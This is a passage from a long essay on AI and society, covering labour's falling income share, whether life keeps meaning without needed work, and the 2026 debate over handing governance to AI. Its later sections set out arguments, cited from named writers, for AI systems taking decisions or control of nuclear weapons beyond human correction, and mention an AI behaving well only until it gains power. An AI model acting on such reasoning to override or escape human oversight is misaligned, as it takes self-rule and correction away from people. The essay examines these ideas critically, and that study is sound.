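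This counts against the idea that ordinary people can worry about only one thing. It is weaker evidence about institutions, where a committee has limited time and a grant can go to only one applicant. O'Sullivan thinks young researchers move towards superintelligence because the funding is there. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that the rules that determine when AI companies must act leave out harms to Black and marginalised people. To find out whether concern about extinction caused such gaps, researchers would need to compare budgets and laws before and after that concern became prominent.

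### What workers receive

Critics who want to show that companies already have too much power need a way to measure it. One possible measure is labour's share of national income, the part that goes to workers as pay and benefits rather than to owners as profit, rent or interest.

The US labor share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). This is the lowest since the series began in 1947, down from 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). Corporate profits rose by 9% in the same quarter. By a broader measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter (Main Street Independent, 2026, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*). The two figures are shares of different totals, so the gap between them doesn't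 show a sudden fall of three percentage points.

The numbers support Marx's followers in one respect, since owners are receiving a larger share of what the economy produces, but they don't show that AI is the cause. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the business figure has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010. This means that about seven to ten of the 11 percentage points lost since 2000 had gone long before ChatGPT appeared. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) quotes Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, as saying that AI has displaced relatively few workers so far. He thinks future inequality will depend partly on whether AI becomes a cheap commodity or a few companies keep most of the gains.

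Labour's share of income can fall while workers' pay rises. If an economy grows from 100 to 150 while labour's share drops from 60% to 53%, workers' income rises from 60 to 79.5. The measure also counts an executive's salary as labour income and a retired nurse's dividends as capital income. It doesn't show who decides what a company builds, or whether a warehouse worker can switch off the device that times her. Still, workers can bargain because employers need them. If machines reduced that need, a falling share would be one of the first signs, and workers would have less power to reverse it.

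### Would a different owner be enough?

Marx could separate a loom from its owner's use of it because a loom has no goals of its own. A misaligned superintelligence would have its own goals, so it would be dangerous even if a workers' cooperative owned it. Democratic ownership would help with a different danger, that a perfectly aligned superintelligence would obey a few people who wanted to rule everyone else. Only better engineering, or a decision not to build the system, would remove the danger of misalignment.

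Changing who owns a factory doesn't always change how people work there. Soviet Russia took factories from private owners, but in 1918 Lenin urged the country to adopt the methods of Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who timed workers' movements and prescribed how they should do each task. This fits Horkheimer and Adorno's suspicion that the habit of control can persist when different people take charge.

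Ownership still affects who can stop a dangerous project. A company with investors and rivals has strong reasons to continue. A government might find it easier to stop, unless it feared that another government would continue. O'Sullivan wants developers to show that a system is safe before they deploy it, and wants international agreements to limit the most dangerous research. These proposals are surprisingly close to what MIRI wants, and Krueger would enforce such limits by controlling the supply of AI chips. But an agency able to find and shut down every large data centre would have enormous power, and a critical theorist would ask who could overrule it.

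## Would life keep its meaning if nobody's effort were needed?

Marx and Marcuse hoped that machines would give working people free time. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes expected this free time with some dread. He predicted that the standard of living in advanced countries would rise four- to eightfold within a century. People would still want to outdo their neighbours, but their other needs would be met. The struggle for subsistence would end, and humanity would lose its traditional purpose.

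People would then face what Keynes called their "permanent problem" of how to use their freedom "to live wisely and agreeably and well". He feared a general nervous breakdown, like the one he thought well-off wives already suffered because they no longer had to cook and clean but found nothing they enjoyed more. He called the idle rich humanity's "advance guard" because they already lived in leisure, and he thought most of them had failed disastrously at it. He hoped a fifteen-hour week would keep everyone else content while they learned to live better.

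Keynes was roughly right about economic growth, but he overestimated how far working hours would fall. Bostrom estimates in Clearer Thinking's interview *The path to utopia* (2024) that people work perhaps 25% less than in Keynes's time. They have spent most of their gains on consumption, much of it to keep up with one another. But if AI could do every job better and more cheaply, nobody would hire people who wanted to work to earn more. People might then get the leisure Keynes predicted without having chosen it.

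### Labour, work and action

In *The Human Condition* (1958), Arendt expected automation to empty the factories within a few decades and leave "a society of laborers without labor". Her fear depends on a distinction between labour, work and action. Labour keeps people alive, and they use up its products almost at once, so someone who cooks dinner has to cook again tomorrow. Work makes lasting things, such as tables and cathedrals, which form a world that outlives its makers. Action takes place directly between people, who begin something new together, as when neighbours found a political party.

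Arendt thought modern societies had come to treat nearly every activity as labour, and that even presidents regarded their office as a job. She concluded that people freed from labour would no longer know what the freedom was for. In an extract in For Work / Against Work's *The Human Condition [1958]*, she rejects Marx's hope that energy no longer spent on drudgery will automatically go into "higher" activities. The same objection applies to Timothy Walker's expectation that machines would turn everyone into philosophers and poets.

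Arendt wrote of this prospect, "Surely, nothing could be worse". She can't have meant it literally, since two pages earlier she had mentioned that people could now destroy all organic life on Earth. Her distinction between labour, work and action is still useful, because AI would affect each differently. It can take over labour, and it can also do work such as designing the cathedral. Action is harder to replace, because if a machine founded the party for the neighbours, they would not have begun anything themselves. But people can act in her sense only if they still have something to decide, and they might not if an AI governed them.

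### What the experience machine leaves out

A life without useful effort could still be very pleasant, but it might lack achievement, the sense of being needed, or contact with reality. It could lack any one of these and still have the others. A woman who climbs a mountain achieves something, though nobody needed her to climb it. A babysitter looking after a child who sleeps all evening is needed but achieves very little.

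The American philosopher Robert Nozick tested whether anything matters besides pleasure in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had done them. They also want to be a certain kind of person and to be in touch with something that people didn't invent.

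Later experiments suggest that people refuse the machine partly because they are attached to the life they have. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine by mistake. 46% wanted to stay when he told them nothing about their real lives, and half still did when he told them they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Dan Weijers found in 2014 that 84% of people refused Nozick's original offer, but when he asked others to choose for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in the machine, 55% chose the machine.

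Much of the resistance to the experience machine disappears when reality is no longer the status quo. People in the reversal test showed a similar attachment to the mugs and chocolate bars they already had. Still, a large minority chose reality for the stranger, which hardly anyone should have done if pleasure were all that mattered to people. The students who stayed may also have felt loyal to the friends and projects they knew, which is a better reason than inertia.

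Susan Wolf, another American philosopher, explains what the person in the tank lacks. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), she argues that a life has meaning when someone is actively and lovingly engaged with things worth engaging with. Both parts are necessary. A doctor bored by her patients does worthwhile work but doesn't love it. The gods condemned Sisyphus to roll a rock uphill forever, and even if they drugged him so that he loved the task, it still wouldn't be worthwhile.

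Wolf admits that she has no complete theory of what makes something worthwhile, so people will disagree about cases. But her account does not require that anyone need your help. Somebody in the comfortable world described earlier could love her friends, play the cello and study the history of Peru, all of which seem worthwhile. If Wolf is right, a life could keep its meaning after useful effort had disappeared.

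### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that superintelligence arrives safely and people use it well, then asks what would be left to live for. He calls the loss of all jobs "shallow redundancy" and thinks a society could cope with it by teaching people to enjoy conversation, nature, sport and the arts.

"Deep redundancy" is worse, because it also affects what people do in their free time. Hammerton (2024), reviewing *Deep Utopia*, gives two of Bostrom's examples. Nobody would need to exercise if tiny robots could condition their muscles overnight, or to study if an AI could edit knowledge directly into their brains. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* adds parenting. If an AI nanny were better for a child in every way, including having the right flaws, then parents who cared for the child themselves would always do some harm.

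People are already replaceable today, but in a different way. If a teacher had never taken her job, someone else would probably have taught the same children about as well. We don't usually think this makes her career pointless, because she was still the one who taught them. In Bostrom's world, though, the children would learn less because she insisted on teaching.

The parenting example is less decisive than it looks. Even now, another couple in town would probably raise your daughter better than you will, but nobody thinks you ought to hand her over. She has a relationship with you, and she wants, among other things, to be loved by her own parents. This argument works as long as the alternative is only modestly better. A parent who refused a nanny that could prevent a serious illness would be harder to defend.

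Calum Chace, who writes about AI, doubts that we could ever run out of problems, because solving one has always revealed several more. He may be right, but new problems would give people a purpose only if people could help to solve them. If an AI were better at solving those too, human effort would still not be needed.

Bostrom answers by listing what would remain. The Independent reports that he calls the items "five rings of defence" against futility, and they are roughly as follows:

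- People could have far more pleasure than they do now. Bostrom thinks we dismiss this too quickly because we picture a drug addict on a dirty mattress.
- Their experiences could be richer as well as more pleasant. They might take delight in beauty, or in truths that nobody can grasp today.
- They could do things that are worth doing for their own sake.
- They could give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do. A golfer's goal includes a limit on the means, since carrying the ball to the hole would not count.
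- Other people and shared traditions could give them purposes that no machine could fulfil for them.

The last of these matters most to anyone who wants to be needed. Suppose Ann cares about Ben's wishes, and Ben wants Ann to do something herself. She can't delegate it without failing to do what he wants. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, finds this a little gimmicky, since Ben could adopt the wish just to give Ann something to do. That version does seem hollow, but people often have such wishes already. A grandmother may have hoped that her descendants would remember her, and a robot that lit a candle every year would not fulfill that hope.

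Bostrom also suspects that we overlook many "quiet values" while there is so much suffering to relieve, much as we can't see the stars by day. With less suffering to relieve, honouring ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape might become more important reasons for acting. This is possible, but it could also be wishful thinking, since people would want to believe it if they had no other reasons left for acting.

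Alexander has two further doubts. He thinks weightlifting would hardly be a sport if scientists could predict exactly how much each person could lift after years of perfect training. And going to church might become like filing a tax return if a superintelligence found out which religion was true. The first doubt seems exaggerated, because most people who enter a marathon already know they won't win. The second is harder to answer for believers who value faith without proof, though many religious people in the past thought they had proof and prayed anyway.

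Alexander likes Bostrom's passing suggestion to keep some zones free of utopia. A climber who fell into a crevasse there could not call for a miraculous rescue. He extends the idea to a farming village whose inhabitants go hungry if the corn fails. The villagers' effort would really be needed, but only because they had chosen to live that way. Their children would not have made that choice, and a child who went hungry so that her parents could feel useful would have a serious complaint.

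### Does meaning require making a difference?

Hammerton explains that, for the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a life is meaningful only if it is directed towards the good in a way that produces value. If machines produced everything of value, life in Bostrom's utopia would not meet that condition. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never properly defends this view against its rivals, or shows how to weigh lost meaning against extra pleasure.

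Bostrom could reply with Keynes's mockery of the "purposive" man, who does not love his cat but only his cat's kittens, or really only the kittens' kittens. If everything we do were valuable only for what it leads to, nothing would have value, because each result would also have to lead to something else. A surgeon's work matters because it gives her patients more years of life, so those years must be worth having even if the patients spend them in the garden.

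I think this shows that a life can be good without being useful, but usefulness may still add something. The surgeon has helped keep people alive, and the patient in the garden hasn't. A person could reasonably regret losing the chance to do what the surgeon did, just as someone can regret never having had children without thinking childless lives are worthless.

### A life of games

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought people without needs would spend their lives playing games. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A runner could reach the finishing line sooner by cutting across the grass, but she accepts a rule against it because she wants to run the race. In Suits's utopia, a man who enjoyed carpentry could have any house he wanted at once. If he built one by hand anyway, he would be playing a game. The same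 would be true of a scientist who tried to rediscover an answer already stored in computers.

At the end of the book, Suits's hero has a worrying vision in which people in utopia discover that they are only playing and decide that such lives are scarcely worth living. So they persuade themselves that handmade houses are better and that the old scientific problems are unsolved. Some mathematicians may be similarly tempted now that AI has proved so many of their conjectures, although Go professionals carried on without needing to pretend.

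John Danaher, a legal scholar and philosopher, makes the fullest case for a life of games in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks that work is bad for most people and that its unpleasant features are hard to reform. Games let people develop skills, make friends and overcome difficulties, and players can leave a game they dislike. His "virtual utopia" includes computer simulations and any other activity, such as football, in which people invent the goals and little depends on the result. This differs from Nozick's tank because the players really make choices and meet one another.

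Danaher fears that automation could turn people into passive recipients of benefits, because it cuts the connection between what they do and what happens in the world. Games restore that connection only inside the game. If an achievement is valuable partly because it is hard and partly because its result is good, winning a chess championship can be as hard as curing malaria, but its result is much less valuable. Danaher also considers a "cyborg utopia", in which people merge with machines so that they can still contribute, but he prefers a life of games, partly because cyborgs might have to keep competing as workers do now.

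His comparison seems fair to games but unfair to everything else people do in their leisure. Someone who listens to a friend's troubles is not trying to overcome an unnecessary obstacle, and neither is someone who watches birds. A life that included these activities as well as games would be less trivial than one of games alone.

### What happened in Marienthal

Philosophers can't observe a world without useful effort, but social scientists have studied people who lost their work. The classic study, *Marienthal* (1933) by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, describes an Austrian village whose textile factory closed in the Great Depression. The village had been lively, with a theatre club, dances and fierce political arguments. After the closure people had far more time, but nobody looked after the park, and library loans fell by 49% in two years even though the library had stopped charging for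 them.

The researchers called this leisure a "tragic gift". They watched the main street from a hidden window and saw that men walked slowly and kept stopping. Of a hundred men, 88 wore no watch. One man, asked to record what he had done each hour, wrote "in the meantime midday comes around" for the late morning. The researchers described the women as "merely unpaid, not really unemployed". Most of them walked faster than the men and hardly stopped, because they still had to cook, clean and mend.

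This evidence for Keynes and Arendt is weaker than it looks, because the villagers were also desperately poor. They lived on about a quarter of their former wages, and one boy had to stay indoors when it rained because his shoes were falling apart. How well families coped depended closely on money. Families classed as unbroken had an average of 34 schillings a month per adult or equivalent, while the worst off, who had given up, had 19. Some of the most energetic villagers had also emigrated before the study began. Clavey (2019) traces the research to Marxist debates about the future of the working class, which may explain its close attention to the decline of politics.

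Ninety years later, the regional employment service tried the opposite experiment in the same place. Between 2020 and 2024 it guaranteed a job to every long-term unemployed resident. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, randomly chose who would start four months earlier and compared the two groups. Those with jobs had more structure in their day, more social contact and a stronger sense of shared purpose. Nobody offered a job after the training turned it down. But the jobs also raised their income, so the comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from the work itself.

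An experiment in Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh separated the effect of work from the effect of pay. In 2022 Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues reported that they had given some refugees simple paid work and others the same money without work. The workers' psychological well-being improved substantially more, and two thirds of them were willing to continue for a time without pay. This is good evidence that work can matter apart from wages, but the refugees had almost nothing else to do and were not free to leave the camps.

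### Why unemployment is a poor guide

Someone who loses a job while everyone else is working loses status as well as something to do. Clemens Hetschko and colleagues showed this in 2014 with German survey data. When long-term unemployed people reached retirement, they became markedly more satisfied with their lives. Their days had hardly changed, but they were no longer expected to have a job. In a world where nobody had a job, people would not have to feel ashamed of being without one.

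Unemployed people also lack company. Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim found in 2014 that the unemployed cheer up at weekends almost as much as workers do, presumably because their friends and families are free. If nobody had to work, friends and families would be free on weekdays too. But in Marienthal the factory had been the centre of social life, and a society without workplaces would need other places where people have to turn up and would be missed if they didn't.

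Retirement is a better comparison, since it is respectable and people expect it. Studies disagree about how it affects health. Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore found that deaths among American men rise by about 2% at 62, the age at which many of them claim a pension and stop work. Other studies find that retirement improves health or barely changes it. The effect seems to depend largely on what the job was like and whether the person wanted to leave it. Retired people can also look back on decades of being useful, unlike somebody who has never worked.

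Most people given unconditional payments in trials so far have kept working. In an American trial reported in 2024, a thousand people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group, mostly to have more leisure, and an early improvement in their mental health faded. In a German trial reported in 2025, people who received €1,200 a month kept working about 40 hours a week and were more satisfied with their lives. These trials suggest that people can cope with needing a job less. They can't show what would happen if nobody needed the recipients' work, because employers still needed it.

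There is little direct evidence yet about people who have lost jobs to AI. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. They measured employment, not how people without jobs spend their days. Even a careful study of those people's lives would mostly describe young people looking for work in a society that still expects them to work.

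### Family, faith and friendship

Most people have never thought their job was the main point of their lives. When the Pew Research Center asked people in 17 rich countries in 2021 what made life meaningful, family came first in 14 of them. In the typical country, 38% mentioned family and 25% mentioned work. Religious traditions have often ranked usefulness lower still. Arendt describes how ancient and medieval thinkers placed contemplation above every kind of activity, and in many descriptions of heaven people have nothing to do except love God.

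This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that life without jobs must be empty. It is a less complete answer to deep redundancy, because family members also like to be useful to one another. The women of Marienthal had a purpose because their children needed clean clothes. A father who has always cooked for his family might feel some loss if a machine cooked better, even though his family loved him as much as before.

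AI raises a similar difficulty for friendship. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom, says a friend told him she would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but no longer felt that way about all her friends. If people want only good advice, machines may soon replace friends as advisers. But a person who calls an old friend after her mother's funeral usually wants to talk to someone who knew her mother and will miss her too, and an AI isn't that person even if it could say wiser things.

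## Should people hand decisions to machines that decide better?

A person who asks an AI for advice can still ignore it, but in the comfortable world described earlier, people no longer have that choice about society's main decisions. They could lose it through a deliberate handover, which AI companies' leaders argued about in autumn 2026, or through many small steps that nobody thought of as a handover.

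### Losing control without a coup

People can influence states, markets and cultures by voting, choosing what to buy and complaining. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that these institutions have served people as well as they have partly because they also needed people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and a religion or a fashion spreads only if people take it up. People can bargain with an institution that needs them, or threaten to leave it.

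AI could weaken this tie step by step.

1. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at one kind of work after another, including management, law and persuasion.
2. Companies, ministries and newspapers that replace people gain an advantage over those that don't.
3. Governments come to live on taxes from automated businesses, and machines staff their offices and armies.
4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them. Rich companies influence the laws, and governments that depend on those companies protect them.
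5. People may keep their votes but lose the means to make anyone respect the result.

This outcome doesn't require an AI to rebel or anyone to want it. People could lose the protection they get when those given orders refuse to carry them out. In 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted an elite unit to storm the Russian parliament building, but its men refused, which machines that followed orders would not have done, and the coup collapsed.

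Oil-rich states offer a partial test of the theory. Governments funded by oil need their citizens' taxes less, and they tend to be less democratic. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one. Good institutions can apparently survive when a government needs its people less, at least if those institutions already exist and the government still needs people for everything else.

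A more serious objection is that people would have AI too. If everyone had an assistant that really served them, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise. But a warning doesn't help much if any company that acts on it alone goes out of business. Similarly, two countries can both know that their arms race is ruinous and still continue it. They would need an agreement that let each check whether the other was complying. AI might help them write one, so the loss of human influence is not inevitable.

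### The quarrel of autumn 2026

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation that AI will take charge "the silent consensus". His essay of that name gives his own view and not the company's, as do all posts on his team's blog (Ball, 2026, *Introducing Intelligence Age*). In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said he despised this expectation and that people in the industry share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

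Ball also argued that believers in the consensus have been wrong about how quickly AI would change society. If someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is fair evidence that institutions change more slowly than technology, but weak evidence about what will happen once AI can do nearly every job. Ball conceded that if companies run by AI begin to beat those run by people, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window".

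*AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company. The article also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that "in life-critical, safety-critical cases" we would want to turn decisions over to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. It cited his 2024 essay, which described one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in people.

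However, Mills also reported that Amodei had said people would often want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions, and that a spokesperson said Anthropic trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

Anthropic's rivals had already been distancing themselves from the idea of handing control to AI, without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

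Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will to AI. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination", and compared the question to old arguments about whether an efficient autocracy would be acceptable. He opposes letting AI govern society but often favours letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. An Axios spokesperson told Newsweek that the outlet stood by its reporting. A second article by Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), quoted his complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

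"Self-rule" describes the subject of this dispute better than "free will", because people under an absolute monarch can still make everyday choices freely but don't govern themselves. The remarks that Axios collected mostly concern tasks, so they don't show that Amodei wants AI to govern. His remark about distributing resources comes closest, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, but he presented it as one possibility.

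Observers disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Williams also cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of people in AI safety support handover, though this is not a survey result.

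Amodei's distinction is sound, but a society could hand over one task after another until AI was in effect governing it. This may start with AI research. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both intend AI to do most of the work of developing better AI, while people read reports that AI has written. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Amodei says people should keep meaningful supervision over this work, but that will be difficult if AI writes reports faster than people can read them.

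### The argument for handing over

The writer Scott Alexander defended the idea in the essay "Against Against Handover". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, names five versions: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The first presumably alludes to the Turkish generals who saw themselves as guardians of Kemal Atatürk's republic. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state only protects people from violence and fraud. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, understands Alexander to favour "God". If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

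The general argument for handover has five steps.

1. Bad decisions about war, medicine and the economy kill people.
2. An AI that was benevolent and wiser than any person would make fewer bad decisions.
3. So if people keep these decisions for themselves, some will die who would otherwise have lived.
4. The wish to decide for ourselves does not justify letting them die.
5. So if we know that an AI is benevolent and wiser, we should let it decide.

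The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) adds in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that machines could be more virtuous than people, because engineers can try to make AI good, whereas human evolution had no such aim. They also expect some decisions to come too fast for any human. They compare handover to representative democracy, in which voters let representatives decide for them. But voters can dismiss their representatives, who also have to live under the laws they pass.

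The third step is too strong. An AI can cure a disease or predict a famine without governing anyone, because it can give its results to a doctor or minister, who will usually welcome them. Keeping control leads to deaths only when people ignore good advice, act on it too slowly or want to do harm. The case for handing over control is therefore much stronger for stopping a nuclear war than for running a hospital.

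### A veto over the missiles

*AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, proposes a handover of roughly this limited kind. As Alexander (2026) explains in *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would locate about 98.5% of the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that both countries can inspect. In the mid-2030s they would pause development once AI is about as capable as the greatest human geniuses, keep it securely contained, and set it to work on alignment.

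Under the plan, people would give the AI the "sovereignty layer" of government around 2040, once they are very certain that it is aligned, and would keep the "policy layer" themselves. An American president would still make day-to-day decisions, but the AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them if somebody attempted a coup and tried to fire them for no reason. The planners think people need this protection because treaties break down and governments cheat.

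Most people would welcome an AI guardian that prevented nuclear war and otherwise left them alone. But a guardian that acts only in emergencies also decides what counts as one. The Turkish army removed elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and both times its leaders said they were protecting the republic. An aligned AI might be far more scrupulous than those generals, but if it were not, nobody could overrule it.

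Rodriguez and Cox write that the plan spends a cautious decade "keeping the whole thing reversible". After the handover, people could take back the missiles only if the AI allowed it. Engineers could try to make the AI corrigible, meaning it would let people correct it or switch it off. But the leader of a coup could also ask for the missiles, so the AI would have to judge which requests were legitimate, and people might disagree with its judgment. Requiring more people to approve a launch would be a less drastic safeguard.

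### Can a country be driven like a car?

Mills reports that people who favor handing decisions to machines cite self-driving cars as an example. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year. If self-driving cars had a tenth as many fatal accidents as human drivers, replacing every human driver would save more than a million lives a year, and most people would give up the pleasure of driving for that. The table compares driving with setting interest rates, which many governments have delegated to central banks, and with governing a country.

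| | Driving | Setting interest rates | Governing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people agree on what counts as success? | Largely | Partly, since lower inflation can cost jobs | No |
| Can anyone check the results? | Yes, over millions of trips | Partly, after a year or two | Rarely, and often too late |
| Who would choose the aim? | The passenger | Usually elected politicians or the law | After a full handover, the AI |
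| Can people take the task back? | Yes | Yes, by changing the law | Perhaps not |

A government can delegate a decision and still choose its aim. In Britain, the Bank of England has set interest rates since 1997, but the government sets the inflation target and Parliament can change the law. An AI could take over many jobs in a similar way, such as sending out ambulances or finding tax fraud. The aim can never be fully separated from the decisions, because even an ambulance service has to decide whether a remote village should wait longer than a city. Elected politicians could still publish a rule for such cases and let the villagers challenge it.

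The comparison with cars therefore supports handing over many of the tasks of government, but not the choice of its aims. A complete handover would also require much more trust than a passenger places in a car, which has to be trusted only on the road, where engineers have tested it. People would have to trust the AI in situations nobody had tested or imagined, where a small difference in values might have enormous consequences.

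### Mill's good despot

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill discussed a similar proposal in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). People had long said that despotism would be the best form of government if the despot were sure to be good. Mill pointed out that such a ruler would also have to see everything, and that the country would then have "one man of superhuman mental activity" managing the affairs of "a mentally passive people". He thought that people who can't influence public affairs stop thinking about them and care less about their fellow citizens.

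This is partly a prediction that people will lose skills they don't use. But Mill also thought choosing was part of a good life. In *On Liberty* (1859), he allowed that somebody who never chose for himself might still end up on a good path, then asked, "what will be his comparative worth as a human being?" *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) describes a friend who set Claude to work on a computer-assisted speedrun of Pokémon Blue, a game he had never run, and had a world record within a couple of days. The record was real, but he could hardly be proud of his playing. People in a country that became peaceful and rich under an AI might likewise find it hard to be proud of their history.

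A defender of handing decisions to AI could reply that a mother whose child dies because of a foolish policy won't be consoled by knowing that citizens made it themselves. The defender could add that most voters have almost no effect on who governs them, and that an AI could leave them free to choose their work, friends and religion. The reply has some force, but citizens can also organise a strike, take the government to court or stand for office, and each of these has changed laws that an individual vote could not.

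Mill, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years, defended despotism over peoples he considered immature, provided that it improved them. The same argument could be used to justify a superintelligence ruling all of us. Defenders of self-rule therefore have to reject Mill's exception to self-rule and deny that superior ability gives anyone a right to rule. Their case then rests on people's moral standing, which they keep even if machines surpass them in ability.

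Teslo asks what democracy would mean under a godlike AI and where most of humanity would consent to it. Supporters could hold a vote, but even a large majority might not be entitled to make the arrangement permanent. Mill argued that freedom doesn't include the right to sell oneself into slavery, because doing so gives up every later choice. A majority that voted for an irreversible handover would also give up the choices of the minority and of people not yet born. People don't consent to the constitution they inherit either, but they can amend it. A handover that ended after ten years unless voters renewed it would largely meet this objection, if the AI could be trusted to step down.

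Bentham's Bulldog thinks the quality of future decisions matters more than whether people get to make them, because those decisions could affect billions of times more conscious beings than there are humans. They worry that people left in charge would refuse to do what is right. One example is the "repugnant conclusion", the view that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. Bentham's Bulldog writes that people probably wouldn't create such a world even if they learned that they ought to. Many readers will take this as a good reason for people to keep the decision. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a compromise in which human values would govern nearby space and AIs would pursue the greatest value in distant space.

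### How would anyone know that the AI was good?

The argument for handover assumes that people know the AI is benevolent. Bentham's Bulldog lists sensible tests to apply before trusting one. It should behave well even in important situations where it could misbehave, do well at philosophy, and prove itself in less important jobs, such as running a company. It should also have stable preferences but be willing to revise its values for good reasons. But the more an AI's values can change, the less people can infer from a test of its present values about how it will govern in thirty years. An AI that was behaving well only until it gained power could also pass many of these tests.

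Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, points out in *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) that a machine's honesty would not be enough reason to hand it decisions. He imagines a charity whose new chief executive never lies to the board and would leave if asked. She might still have a different philosophy or be more willing to take risks, and lead the charity in a direction the board never wanted.

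Waiting for better evidence would have a cost, but a simple calculation suggests that it is often worth paying. About 62 million people die each year. Suppose that a benevolent AI government would prevent 20 million of those deaths, that no adviser could prevent them without governing, and that a malevolent one would kill all eight billion people. A year's delay would then save lives overall if it reduced the risk of choosing a malevolent AI by more than

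20 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.0025, or a quarter of a percentage point

The assumption about advisers favours handing over decisions, so the true threshold is probably lower. The calculation also leaves out permanent servitude, which would be another reason to wait. But once a year of testing reduces the risk by less than the threshold, the calculation favours going ahead, and only an argument about self-rule or consent could justify refusing.

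Even a handover that people could legally reverse might become permanent in practice. After forty years of good AI government, hardly anyone would have negotiated a treaty or managed an epidemic. People might still review the AI's proposals, but difficult work is hard to judge if you have never done anything like it. They would see little reason to pay for human officials to practise while everything was going well.

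Opponents of handover have to explain what they would do instead. Mowshowitz argues that every alternative he knows of is worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence. He discusses Boaz Barak's proposal that people use aligned AIs to monitor the others and keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Barak accepts that this would require limiting the pace of progress, but Mowshowitz says Barak has no good way to set or enforce a limit. If Mowshowitz is right, Altman, Wang and Amodei can't simply reject handover, and need to explain how people would stay in charge of the ever more capable AI their companies are building.

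### What does "human control" mean?

Governments have begun to promise human control of AI without settling what that means. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a statement his office titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed AI in Shenzhen earlier that month. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks mentioned that agreement.

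An officer who approves two hundred targets an hour on an AI's recommendation takes part in each decision but isn't really making any of them. Kokotajlo compares such arrangements to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is law, but someone trying to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier. Kokotajlo therefore distinguishes letting AIs make the decisions from trusting them with enough power to seize control if they chose. He expects people to trust AIs with that much power too early, while the risks are still high, and then to keep humans in the loop long after they have stopped contributing anything.

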